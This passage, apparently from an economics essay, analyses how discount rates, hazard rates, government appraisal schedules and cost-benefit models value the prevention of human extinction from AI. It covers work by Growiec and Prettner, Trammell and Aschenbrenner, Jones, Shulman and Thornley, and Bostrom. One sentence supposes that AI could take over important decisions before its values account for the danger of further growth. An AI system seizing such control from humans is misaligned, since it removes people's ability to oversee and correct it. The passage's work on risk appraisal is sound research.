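Here θ (theta) plays the same role as η and also measures aversion to risk. If θ is above 1, wellbeing cannot exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, and their main example uses 1.5, which limits wellbeing to 2. Since C already accounts for growth, the planner's discount rate corresponds to δ.

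Without discounting, the planner never accepts an option that is certain to end in extinction. A future in which humanity survives for ever has infinite value, and a future that ends has finite value, even after a million years of abundance. With discounting, the planner will trade distant generations for faster growth now. These are Growiec and Prettner's results for 30% growth and a θ of 1.5:

| Discount rate | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
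|---|---|---|
| 5% | 118 years after the takeover | 0.28% |
| 3% | 196 years | 0.28% |
| 1% | 613 years | 0.22% |
| 0.2% | 3,567 years | 0.08% |

At a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept the death of everyone alive in the 2220s, and the loss of all who might have followed, in return for two centuries of rapid growth, but would refuse a 1% chance of extinction today for the same growth. These choices are consistent because the faster growth adds only about 0.28% to the discounted value of the future. Everything after year 196 also makes up about 0.28% of that value, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of extinction today. A 1% chance would outweigh the gain from growth.

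That gain is so small because people in the model are already almost as well off as they could be. The published results imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value, which puts people today at 99.5% of the maximum possible well-being. If consumption started at 100 times that level, the same equations would give an acceptable risk of about 6% at a 3% discount rate, and 1.7% at 0.2%. The planner would still be more cautious at the lower rate, but would accept risks about twenty times as large as in the published results.

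If θ is 1, wellbeing has no ceiling, and a lower discount rate can make the planner accept more risk. The acceptable chance of immediate extinction is then 45% at a discount rate of 3% and 88% at 0.2%. Growth of 30% a year makes distant people extremely well off, and a patient planner gives their wellbeing more weight, so the potential gain justifies a very large risk. Growiec and Prettner comment that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk. That is true when θ is 1, but when θ is 1.5, the acceptable risk falls as the discount rate drops from 3% to 0.2%. Caring about future people therefore supports caution only if there is a limit to how much better their lives could be than ours, or at least if extra wealth adds little to their wellbeing.

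A discount rate of exactly zero causes a different problem when outcomes are uncertain. Any chance of surviving forever has infinite expected value, so the planner's sum is infinite whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 50%.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up for safety if nobody could stop AI development. They set θ to 1, the value that makes growth most attractive while staying close to the usual estimates. To avoid certain extinction after 100 years, the planner would permanently give up 92% of consumption at a discount rate of 3%, but only 27% at 5%. The 92% cut is less drastic than it sounds, because at 30% growth consumption would return to its original level in about eight and a half years.

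## Extinction risk as a reason to discount

Like Sidgwick, most critics of pure time preference make one exception, for uncertainty about whether later people will exist. If there is a 40% chance that humanity will die out before 2500, a policy meant to help people in 2500 has a 60% chance of helping anyone, so its expected benefit is 40% smaller than if humanity were certain to survive. This doesn't imply that people in 2500 would matter less than we do.

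### How a hazard rate works like a discount rate

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If extinction has a constant hazard rate h, humanity survives for t years with probability e^(−ht). Multiplying this by the weight for pure time preference, e^(−δt), gives e^(−(δ + h)t), so h simply adds to δ. If wellbeing stays at today's level for as long as humanity survives, the whole future is worth

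∫₀^∞ e^(−(δ + h)t) dt = 1 / (δ + h)

years of today's wellbeing. With no pure time preference, this is 1/h, the number of years humanity can expect to last.

Stern's climate review used a rate of this kind, 0.1% a year. Stern rejected pure time preference on ethical grounds and included the rate to allow for extinction, much as British official discount rates include an allowance for catastrophe. A 0.1% annual risk implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century and an expected future of 1,000 years. Humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

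Some estimates are higher. In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk at 1 in 6 over the coming century. (Ord also counts catastrophes that leave survivors with no hope of recovery.) If every century were that dangerous, the yearly hazard rate would be about 0.18%. The last three columns show what the future would be worth, in years of today's wellbeing:

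| Risk per century | Hazard rate per year | δ = 0 | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 100,000 | 100 | 33 |
| 9.5% (Stern) | 0.1% | 1,000 | 91 | 32 |
| 1 in 6 | 0.18% | 550 | 85 | 31 |

For someone who already discounts wellbeing at 3%, making the future about 180 times as dangerous takes only two years off its value.

### The paradox of doom

If danger works like a discount rate, people who see more danger ahead should care less about what happens later. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, follow this thought to an uncomfortable conclusion. They suppose that humanity goes extinct each year with probability M and that, if it survives, each person dies with probability m, whatever their age. A purely selfish person weights consumption t years from now by her chance of being alive to enjoy it:

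(1 − m)^t (1 − M)^t

For small risks, her discount rate is about m + M, because it makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or with everyone else. If m is 1.25%, which gives her about 80 more years on average, and M is 0.1%, her rate is about 1.35%.

Now suppose that she cares about her descendants as much as herself. If the birth rate is b, her family grows by a factor of (1 + b)(1 − m) each year, and the weight becomes

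(1 + b)^t (1 − m)^t (1 − M)^t

If births exactly replace deaths, b and m cancel out and her discount rate falls to M, or 0.1%. She can plan for the distant future despite her own mortality, because a descendant will enjoy what she leaves behind. Having children hedges against her own death but not against extinction, which would kill the children too. Growiec and Prettner also try an evolutionary version, in which M still counts in full but births only partly make up for deaths, because a child carries only half of each parent's genes.

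So if people come to believe that M is higher, their discount rate rises by the same amount, however much they care about their descendants. Suppose their estimate of M rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. For the woman who cares about her family, the present value of an investment that will produce 100 units of wellbeing in 50 years falls from 95 units to 58. Growiec and Prettner conclude that recognising a greater risk of extinction makes people less patient and so less willing to pay to prevent it, which makes extinction even more likely.

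Growiec and Prettner offer this as one explanation for why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes, but it seems weak. They cite a review of experiments in which people discounted the future by an average of 33% a year, and macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. A hazard rate of 0.1% is a tiny part of either. They also observe that politicians mostly behave as if the risk of extinction were zero. If so, fear of extinction can't explain politicians' impatience today, though it could become an obstacle if they took the risk seriously.

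### Risks that people can reduce

A more basic problem is that the woman in this model takes M as given. That is reasonable if she is deciding whether to pay for a bridge, since the bridge won't affect M. But paying for AI safety is meant to lower M. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for measures people believe will reduce the risk, and this exception covers almost anything people would support to prevent extinction.

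To see how much it matters, we can divide the hazard rate into a part that a safety programme would remove for good and a background part that it can't affect. With no pure time preference, the programme changes humanity's expected future as follows:

| Background risk per year | Removable risk per year | Years without the programme | Years with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
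| 0.1% | 1% | 91 | 1,000 | 909 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91 | 100 | 9 |
| 1% | 1% | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The programme is worth more when it removes a larger risk, and much less when the background risk is larger. The paradox therefore holds for background risk but not for the risk the programme removes.

It can return if prevention is slow. Suppose the programme takes 50 years to work and the background risk is 0.1% a year. If the removable risk is 1% a year, the programme adds an expected 524 years. If the removable risk is 5% a year, it adds only 77, because humanity has a 92% chance of dying out before the programme is finished. A high removable risk is then a reason to look for faster measures.

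Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, also separate the two kinds of risk. They include unavoidable natural risk in the discount rate and let a planner choose how much to spend on reducing the risks that people create. They cite an estimate, based on past natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species, that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. Discounting for natural extinction alone would leave a future worth at least 870,000 years, so nearly all of Stern's 0.1% must come from human activity.

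### When danger persists

Even when people create a risk, we may be unable to reduce it today, since we can't control what governments or AI developers will do in 2300. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) uses this to challenge the common belief that a high risk of extinction makes prevention overwhelmingly important. Extending a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, he argues that a high risk tends to weaken the case for prevention.

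In the simplest version, every century carries the same risk r, and every century that humanity survives is equally valuable. Humanity can then expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries. If we could remove this century's risk, we would be sure to survive this century and then face the same prospects as we do now, so the expected gain is exactly one century. At a risk of 1 in 6, the expected number of centuries rises from 5 to 6. At 1 in 1,000, it rises from 999 to 1,000. As Thorstad points out, the value of reducing the risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. But gaining that century requires cutting the risk by almost 17 percentage points in the first case and only 0.1 points in the second.

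The difference is large for the developer who takes a 1% risk of killing everyone now. If each later century carries a 1-in-6 risk of extinction, humanity's expected future is about 550 years, and the developer's decision shortens it by 5.5 years. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 per century, the expected future is about 100,000 years, and the decision shortens it by 1,000 years. With 100 million births a year, that means 550 million fewer expected lives in the first case and 100 billion fewer in the second. So on the total view, people who expect nuclear war or an engineered plague to wipe out humanity within a few centuries should be less troubled by the developer's 1% risk than people who are optimistic about everything else.

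On a person-affecting view the later centuries hardly matter, and the 1% risk costs each living person about 0.4 years in either case.

Persistent danger also weakens the case for one developer to stop alone. Suppose ten developers each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, on top of a background risk of 0.1%. The first to stop lowers the total from 1.1% to 1%, which extends the expected future by 9 years. If the other nine have already stopped, the tenth lowers the total from 0.2% to 0.1% and adds 500 years. An agreement that stopped all ten would add 909 years, a hundred times as much as one developer would add alone.

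### The time of perils

Ord's 1 in 6 is an estimate for this century and doesn't imply that later centuries will be as dangerous. Humanity may be in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which we are able to destroy ourselves but have not yet learned to protect ourselves. If the danger then passes, the results are very different:

| Risk per century | Expected future | Gain from removing this century's risk |
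|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 forever | 550 years | 100 years |
| 1 in 6 for twenty centuries, then 1 in 1,000 | 3,100 years | 620 years |
| 1 in 6 for one century, then 1 in 100 | 8,400 years | 1,700 years |
| 1 in 6 for one century, then 1 in 1,000 | 83,400 years | 16,700 years |

Prevention is enormously valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. It isn't enough for this century to be the most dangerous one. In the third row, later centuries are about seventeen times as safe as this one, but the gain is only a tenth of that in the last row.

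AI could make either future more likely. If most of the danger lies in building the first systems that are more capable than people, and those systems turn out to be safe, they might help prevent plagues, wars and the release of more dangerous AI. The time of perils could then end within decades. But if each generation of AI brings a new chance of disaster, the risk will last as long as people keep building new generations.

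### Whether growth makes humanity safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect the danger to pass. In their model, a society with technology A could consume up to A, but it consumes only a share x and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

h = h₀ · A^α · x^β

where h₀ is a constant, α measures how much danger new technology adds, and β measures how well sacrifices for safety work. They illustrate it with α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and society consumes as much as it can, the hazard rate doubles. If society keeps its consumption level and spends the whole gain on safety, x falls by half and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it also falls by half. Growth can pay for safety in this way only if β is greater than α.

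A poor society gets so much from extra consumption that it accepts the danger. As people get richer, extra consumption does them less good and they have more to lose, so a planner eventually spends heavily on safety, even without caring much about distant generations. The hazard rate rises and then falls, as pollution does when a country develops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve". But the hazard rate falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if η, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, is above 1.

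In their simulation, η is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, and today's hazard rate is Stern's 0.1%. The hazard rate starts to fall after about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. They chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast.

Faster progress makes humanity safer in this model because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. If progress stopped forever, the hazard rate would stay above zero and extinction would eventually be certain. But a sudden leap equal to ten years of progress raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. If an AI system produced that leap but carried its own risk of extinction, any risk above about 1.1% would leave humanity less likely to survive than without it, so the developer's 1% would cancel almost the whole benefit.

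Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the risk of building such a system transition risk, which comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, the speed of progress doesn't affect the total risk. If experiments are more dangerous when developers run many at once, going faster makes extinction more likely. In a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that transition risk can limit that rate, but that the rate stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

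This result supports racing to build AI less than it may seem, because it depends on all technologies speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safeguards improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival drops from positive to zero. They also say their argument does not count against regulating risky technologies, since growth in their model makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

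Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils but doubts that it works. According to Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's later paper, he objects that an early version of the model treated consumption as the source of risk, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. The 2024 version partly addresses this objection by making the hazard rate rise with technology. But it still assumes that β is greater than α, meaning that spending on safety can reduce risk faster than technology raises it, and nobody has measured either number for AI.

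The model also depends on someone choosing the right amount of safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the balance between speed and safety depends on market structure, resources and institutions, so a rich society with badly regulated competition may never reach the safer part of the curve. Growiec and Prettner, in their work on the economics of AI doom, add that the Kuznets curve assumes humans remain in charge as they get richer. If AI takes over important decisions before its values account for the danger of further growth, it may never make the sacrifices that a wealthy human society would choose.

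## Declining discount rates in government appraisal

Officials comparing a railway with a hospital take the discount rate from a government manual. Some governments publish a rate that falls for benefits further in the future, which gives later generations more weight than a constant rate does. The argument for a falling rate can rest on uncertainty about the right rate alone, without a view about how much future people matter.

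### Averaging weights instead of rates

The economist Martin Weitzman made the argument in 1998. Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 7% forever, with equal chances, and nobody yet knows which. It is tempting to average the two and use 4%. But an appraisal multiplies each benefit by its weight, 1/(1 + r)^t, so Weitzman averaged the weights:

w(t) = ½ × 1/1.01^t + ½ × 1/1.07^t

The effective rate is the constant rate that would give the same weight, w(t)^(−1/t) − 1.

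| Years from now | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 3.9% |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.034 | 0.321 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 400 | 0.019 | almost 0 | 0.009 | 1.2% |

Suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, and a future benefit is valued at the average of its present values under the two rates. After a century the 7% case adds almost nothing to that average, so the effective rate falls towards 1%. A benefit in year 400 counts about 60,000 times as much as it would at a constant 4%, the mean of the two rates.

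Weitzman's argument depends on the rate staying wherever it settles. If a new coin toss picked 1% or 7% every year, the weight would shrink by the same factor of 0.962 each year, and the effective rate would stay at 3.9% forever. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the British Treasury, looked for such persistence in British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. They found that ordinary swings in growth were too small and too brief to make the rate fall much. The possibility of a long era of slow growth lowers it by 0.75 percentage points at 100 years, with little further decline after that. This fall is much smaller than the one in Weitzman's example with 1% and 7%.

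### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

The economist Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that the same reasoning seems to lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a government can spend $1 on a project that pays $100 in a century, or invest the dollar at a return of either 1% or 7%. By Weitzman's method, the $100 is worth about $18.50 today, so the project is an excellent buy. But the invested dollar would grow to either $2.70 or $868, an average of $435, which makes the project's $100 look like a very poor return. Averaging future values this way gives an effective rate of 6.3% at 100 years and 6.8% at 400, rising towards the highest possible rate instead of falling towards the lowest.

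Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010. Both methods add up dollars from different scenarios as if a dollar were equally valuable in each. But if investments return 7% for a century, people will end up much richer, and an extra dollar will do them much less good. In the simplest case, a dollar in year 100 is worth 1/868 of a dollar today if the return is 7%, and 1/2.70 if it is 1%. The invested dollar is worth exactly $1 in today's terms in both scenarios. The project's $100 is worth 12 cents at 7% and $37 at 1%, which averages to Weitzman's $18.50.

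This simple case assumes that a dollar today is equally valuable in both scenarios. If it isn't, the probabilities need adjusting, but the effective rate still falls towards the lowest possible one.

### The British schedule

Britain adopted falling rates in 2003 in the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending. Until October 2026 the rate for the first 30 years was 3.5%. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance from February of that year, builds it from the Ramsey formula with one addition:

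r = δ + L + ηg = 0.5% + 1% + (1 × 2%) = 3.5%

L is an allowance for catastrophic risk. The rate then drops to 3% and later to 2.5%, because these components become more uncertain further into the future. Effects on health and life are discounted at lower rates, which leave out ηg on the grounds that an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as people get richer.

Freeman and Groom recommended new rates in June 2026. They also proposed a special category called "social insurance" for projects that pay off most when society is in severe trouble, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the worst terrorist attacks.

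| Years from now | Standard rate before October 2026 | Health and life before October 2026 | Freeman and Groom, standard | Freeman and Groom, social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3% | 1.29% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 1.07% | 2.25% | 0.75% |

In September the Treasury announced that the main rate would fall to 3%, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The chancellor confirmed the cut in the Budget. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

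The allowance for catastrophic risk is the part of the old formula most relevant to extinction, but it was never clear what it measured. Freeman and Groom note that it mixed existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that projects become obsolete, in unspecified proportions. If the whole 1% allowance had been a yearly risk of extinction, humanity would have had a 63% chance of dying out within a century. The Treasury presumably didn't think the risk was that high.

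Freeman and Groom keep the 1% but justify it differently. They treat it as compensation for the fact that most projects return the most when the economy is doing well and people need the money least. Their formula accounts for disasters separately, which lowers the rate by 0.5 points, whereas a hazard rate would raise it. The difference is that a disaster with survivors gives us more reason to save, because the survivors are poorer and each extra pound matters more to them, while extinction leaves nobody to save for.

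### France, New Zealand and the United States

France introduced a declining discount rate in 2005, starting at 4% and falling towards 2% for the distant future. In 2024, New Zealand's Treasury replaced its default rate of 5% with a rate of 2% for non-commercial public projects, which falls to 1.5% after 30 years and 1% after 100. The rate for commercial projects is 8%.

In 2003 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Circular A-4, which told agencies to appraise regulations using discount rates of both 3% and 7%, and let them add a lower rate for rules that affect later generations. A 2023 revision set the main rate at 2%, with lower rates for the distant future. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version. OMB (2026) also publishes yearly rates under Circular A-94, but those are for leases and cost-effectiveness studies.

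The table shows how much these choices affect the value of a benefit in year 300. Such a benefit has formally counted for nothing in British appraisals since 2018, when HM Treasury limited present value calculations to 125 years. The table does not apply that limit and continues each schedule's last rate forever. The final column gives the present value of a constant yearly benefit that never ends, as a multiple of one year's benefit today.

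| Schedule | Value today of one unit in year 300 | Value of the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| US, 7% | 1/650,000,000 | 14 years |
| Flat 3.5% | 1/30,000 | 29 years |
| US, 3% | 1/7,100 | 33 years |
| Britain before October 2026, standard | 1/2,700 | 31 years |
| Freeman and Groom, standard | 1/1,100 | 37 years |
| New Zealand, non-commercial | 1/38 | 66 years |
| Britain before October 2026, health and life | 1/31 | 79 years |
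| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | 1/13 | 102 years |

The old British schedule gives a benefit in year 300 eleven times the weight it would have at a flat 3.5%, but it adds only about two years' worth of benefits to the total value of the future. The rate starts to fall only after year 30, when a benefit has already lost almost two-thirds of its weight. Starting with a low rate therefore gives later generations much more weight than starting with a high rate and lowering it over time.

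The February guidance also called for a second calculation, without pure time preference, for projects with effects lasting more than 50 years. In that calculation, a unit in year 300 is worth 1/286 of a unit today. Freeman and Groom would drop it and have departments show the undiscounted benefits over time, so that ministers can openly argue about fairness between generations.

### Do falling rates make plans inconsistent?

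A government that discounts the distant future at a lower rate than the near future may reverse a decision only because time has passed. Suppose that in early 2026 British officials consider spending £100 million in 2066 on a project that will return £138 million in 2076. They discount those ten years at 3%, so the return is worth £102.7 million in 2066 and the plan passes. If officials in 2066 apply the same schedule, they discount the same ten years at 3.5%, because those years are now in the near future. The return is then worth only £97.8 million, and they cancel the project.

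If the discount rate falls only because people are more impatient about the near future, planning is inconsistent over time. Weitzman's rate falls because the right rate is uncertain. In his example, officials will have learned by 2066 whether it is 1% or 7%. They should build the project if the rate is 1% and cancel it if the rate is 7%. A planner in 2026 would want them to do that, so changing the plan in response to the new information is consistent.

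That is a good defence of the theory but a weaker one of the practice. Officials who restart the same schedule every year haven't learned anything new. The British Treasury kept its main rate at 3.5% for more than twenty years, using a growth figure from 1949–1999. Regular reviews would help, because new evidence about growth could then change the schedule. It would also help to tie the lower rates to calendar dates, so that the rate for years after 2056 was 3% whether officials did the appraisal in 2026 or 2066.

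### What the schedules do for extinction risk

On the total view, the developer's 1% risk means an expected loss of 1 billion future lives over the next thousand years. If officials discounted each life from its date of birth at the old British rates for health and life, the total would fall to about 79 million. The 125-year limit would reduce it to about 60 million. At a flat 3.5%, it would be 29 million. The low rates give future generations about as much weight as the 80 million expected deaths among the living. This is a big improvement on 3.5%, but it still leaves out more than nine-tenths of the expected loss.

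Even the lowest rates in the table eventually reduce the value of future benefits to almost nothing. Under Freeman and Groom's rates for social insurance, a benefit 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/2,500 of the same benefit today. This discounting hardly matters on a strict person-affecting view.

How officials value a life can matter more than which discount schedule they choose. Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate health rate, convert health benefits into money, and discount the money like any other benefit. They suggest that the money value of health could grow by about 2% a year. If that growth and their standard discount rates continued, a life in year 300 would count for about a third of a life today. With growth of 1.5%, their forecast for consumption growth, it would count for a thirteenth. They warn that long-term appraisals are "hypersensitive" to the discount rate.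 Small errors in the growth rate of life's value compound in the same way.

A deeper problem is that these schedules are for projects whose users will exist whether or not the project goes ahead. A new railway makes journeys quicker for passengers in 2100, and officials can reasonably ask how much richer than us those passengers will be. But an AI safety programme may determine whether anyone is alive then. The British guidance gives a rate for discounting lives but no rule on whether a life that never starts counts as a loss, and lowering the rate doesn't settle that question.

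The social insurance category looks closer to AI safety, since both deal with rare disasters. But that category has a lower rate because its benefits arrive when people are poor. If an AI safety programme prevents extinction and the AI then makes everyone rich, most of the programme's benefits will go to rich people. The stronger reason for a low rate is the one used for the old health rates, which applies here because the programme saves lives.

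Freeman and Groom recommend a full welfare analysis, instead of relying on a standard schedule of discount rates, for horizons beyond 125 years and for projects big enough to change the growth of the whole economy. For irreversible losses, they prefer methods that put a value on keeping options open. They make that point about the environment, but it also applies to AI, because a government that delays a dangerous system for five years can still approve it later, while nobody can reverse an extinction.

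No government appears to have published an appraisal that applies any of these schedules to the risk of extinction from AI. Neither the February guidance nor Freeman and Groom's summary report mentions AI. Such an appraisal could still arise in Britain, because departments also have to use HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), last updated in October 2026, to assess new regulations. The costs of a law that delayed advanced AI would mostly fall within the first few decades, when discounting reduces them least. Officials would first have to decide whether the law's benefits included the lives of people who would otherwise never be born.

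## What the risk costs when only living people count

Officials who left unborn people out of such an appraisal could still find a strong case for spending more on AI safety. At $10 million per statistical life, an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. If the danger is ten or twenty years away, that is roughly 5–10% of income each year until then. Jones (2025), which Leigh cites, builds on this calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, and its baseline counts only living people. As a precedent, Jones points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

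### Jones's spending rule

The $100,000 would be the right price for removing the whole risk, but nobody can sell that. Jones therefore models a typical person who divides an income y between consumption and safety spending x. Extinction may happen once, at the end of a period of several years, with a probability p(x) that falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) · β · V

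where u is the wellbeing from consumption, V is the value of the rest of their life if humanity survives, and β discounts it for the wait. At the best level of spending, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar consumed. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = ε · p · v

Here ε is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and annual consumption is $56,000, v is about 180. With an ε of only 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so even weak safety measures would justify spending nearly 2% of GDP.

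In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% and people have ten years to prepare. Unlimited spending would remove half of the risk, and spending equal to one full year's GDP would remove half of that half. If people spend a share s of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

p = 0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−10s)

The best share is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. Jones also changes one assumption at a time:

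| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| People have 20 years to prepare | 10.2% | 0.62% |
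| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The future generation in the last row is as large as today's population, and Jones values each newborn's life at twice that of an average living American, who is about 40. The lives at stake are worth more than three times as much as in the baseline, but spending rises less than twofold because baseline spending already removes two-thirds of the removable risk. If we count the 100 billion people who could be born over the next thousand years on the same terms, the equation gives spending of 51% of GDP, and the risk falls only to 0.51%.

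The best amount can also be zero, if even the first dollar would do more good as consumption than as safety spending. With the other baseline values unchanged, this happens when the starting risk is below about 0.24%. Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including starting risks from 0% to 2% and removable shares of that risk from 0% to 100%. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so 33.1% is not the probability that safety spending is a waste. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4% of GDP and lowered the proportion of runs with zero spending to 15%.

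A later version is Jones's chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Its summary keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States and quotes Jones as saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

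### What the discussants questioned

The model's least certain numbers are for what safety spending can achieve, because nobody has measured them. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, put all US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP at the time. Jones's baseline safety budget would have been about sixteen times as large, and it is hard to say what researchers would do with it. Lashkari also doubted the comparison with Covid, where the deaths were obvious and the cost of preventing them was fairly clear.

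Two of Lashkari's other points could raise or lower the amount worth spending now. People who distrust any single estimate of the risk may prefer to plan for the worst plausible one, and in Jones's table a 2% risk justifies spending 23.2% of GDP. But people will learn more about the danger as AI develops, which may be a reason to hold back some of the money until they know where to spend it.

*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) questions Jones's use of the value of a statistical life. Jones has to assume that the cost of extinction equals the sum of the costs of each death, and society may not see extinction that way. Also, people who buy a safer car mainly protect themselves, whereas AI safety protects every country, whoever pays for it. That may keep governments from paying, but it doesn't show that Jones's figure is too high for the world as a whole.

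### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a more modest proposal that needs no model of the whole economy. They apply the standard US test for safety rules to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war). This gives the average American about a 1% risk of dying in such a disaster within ten years, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

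They propose a programme of prevention that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and, in their judgement, lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Its value to Americans follows in four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
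3. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation was using, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, they are worth $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive in 2025. So the programme's benefits exceed its cost even if neither foreigners nor people born later count. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a cut in risk of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

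The cut of 0.1 points is a judgement rather than a measurement. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The AI part is easy to justify by itself, because if a cut of 0.1 points is worth $517 billion, then $10 billion is well spent as long as it lowers the risk by about 1 in 50,000.

Shulman and Thornley think the appeal to future generations would justify too much. If the loss of those generations would outweigh everything else, a government should accept extreme costs for tiny cuts in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for this, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley therefore advise people who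 care about the far future to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they argue would reduce extinction risk by almost as much as the extreme policies would. Jones's equation gives a similar result, since raising spending from 15.8% to 51% of GDP removes only another 0.15 points of risk.

This argument is about what a democracy will accept, so it doesn't show that the total view is false. Some measures also fail the ordinary test because they do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges that would help civilisation recover. They would fund these only as far as citizens are willing to pay.

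Voters may not even pay for the protection that cost-benefit analysis recommends. Chevalier generously estimates that the US has spent $3 billion on deflecting asteroids. By her rough estimate, this lowered the risk that an asteroid wipes out the US population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, at $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value Jones uses. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans said NASA should not do this work. The low cost per life could just mean that the first asteroid defences were cheap, but a government that valued each life at $7.5 million would probably have kept spending.

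### Bostrom's case for launching

Counting only the living can also justify taking enormous risks. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to having dangerous surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will otherwise die, and about 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that served us well might cure nearly all diseases and reverse ageing.

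Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they would have 1,400. Launching at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends on how much life people stand to gain. If a successful launch gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%. Discounting matters too. At 3% a year, Bostrom's equations put the limit for the 1,400-year case at 44%, because most of the extra years are so far away.

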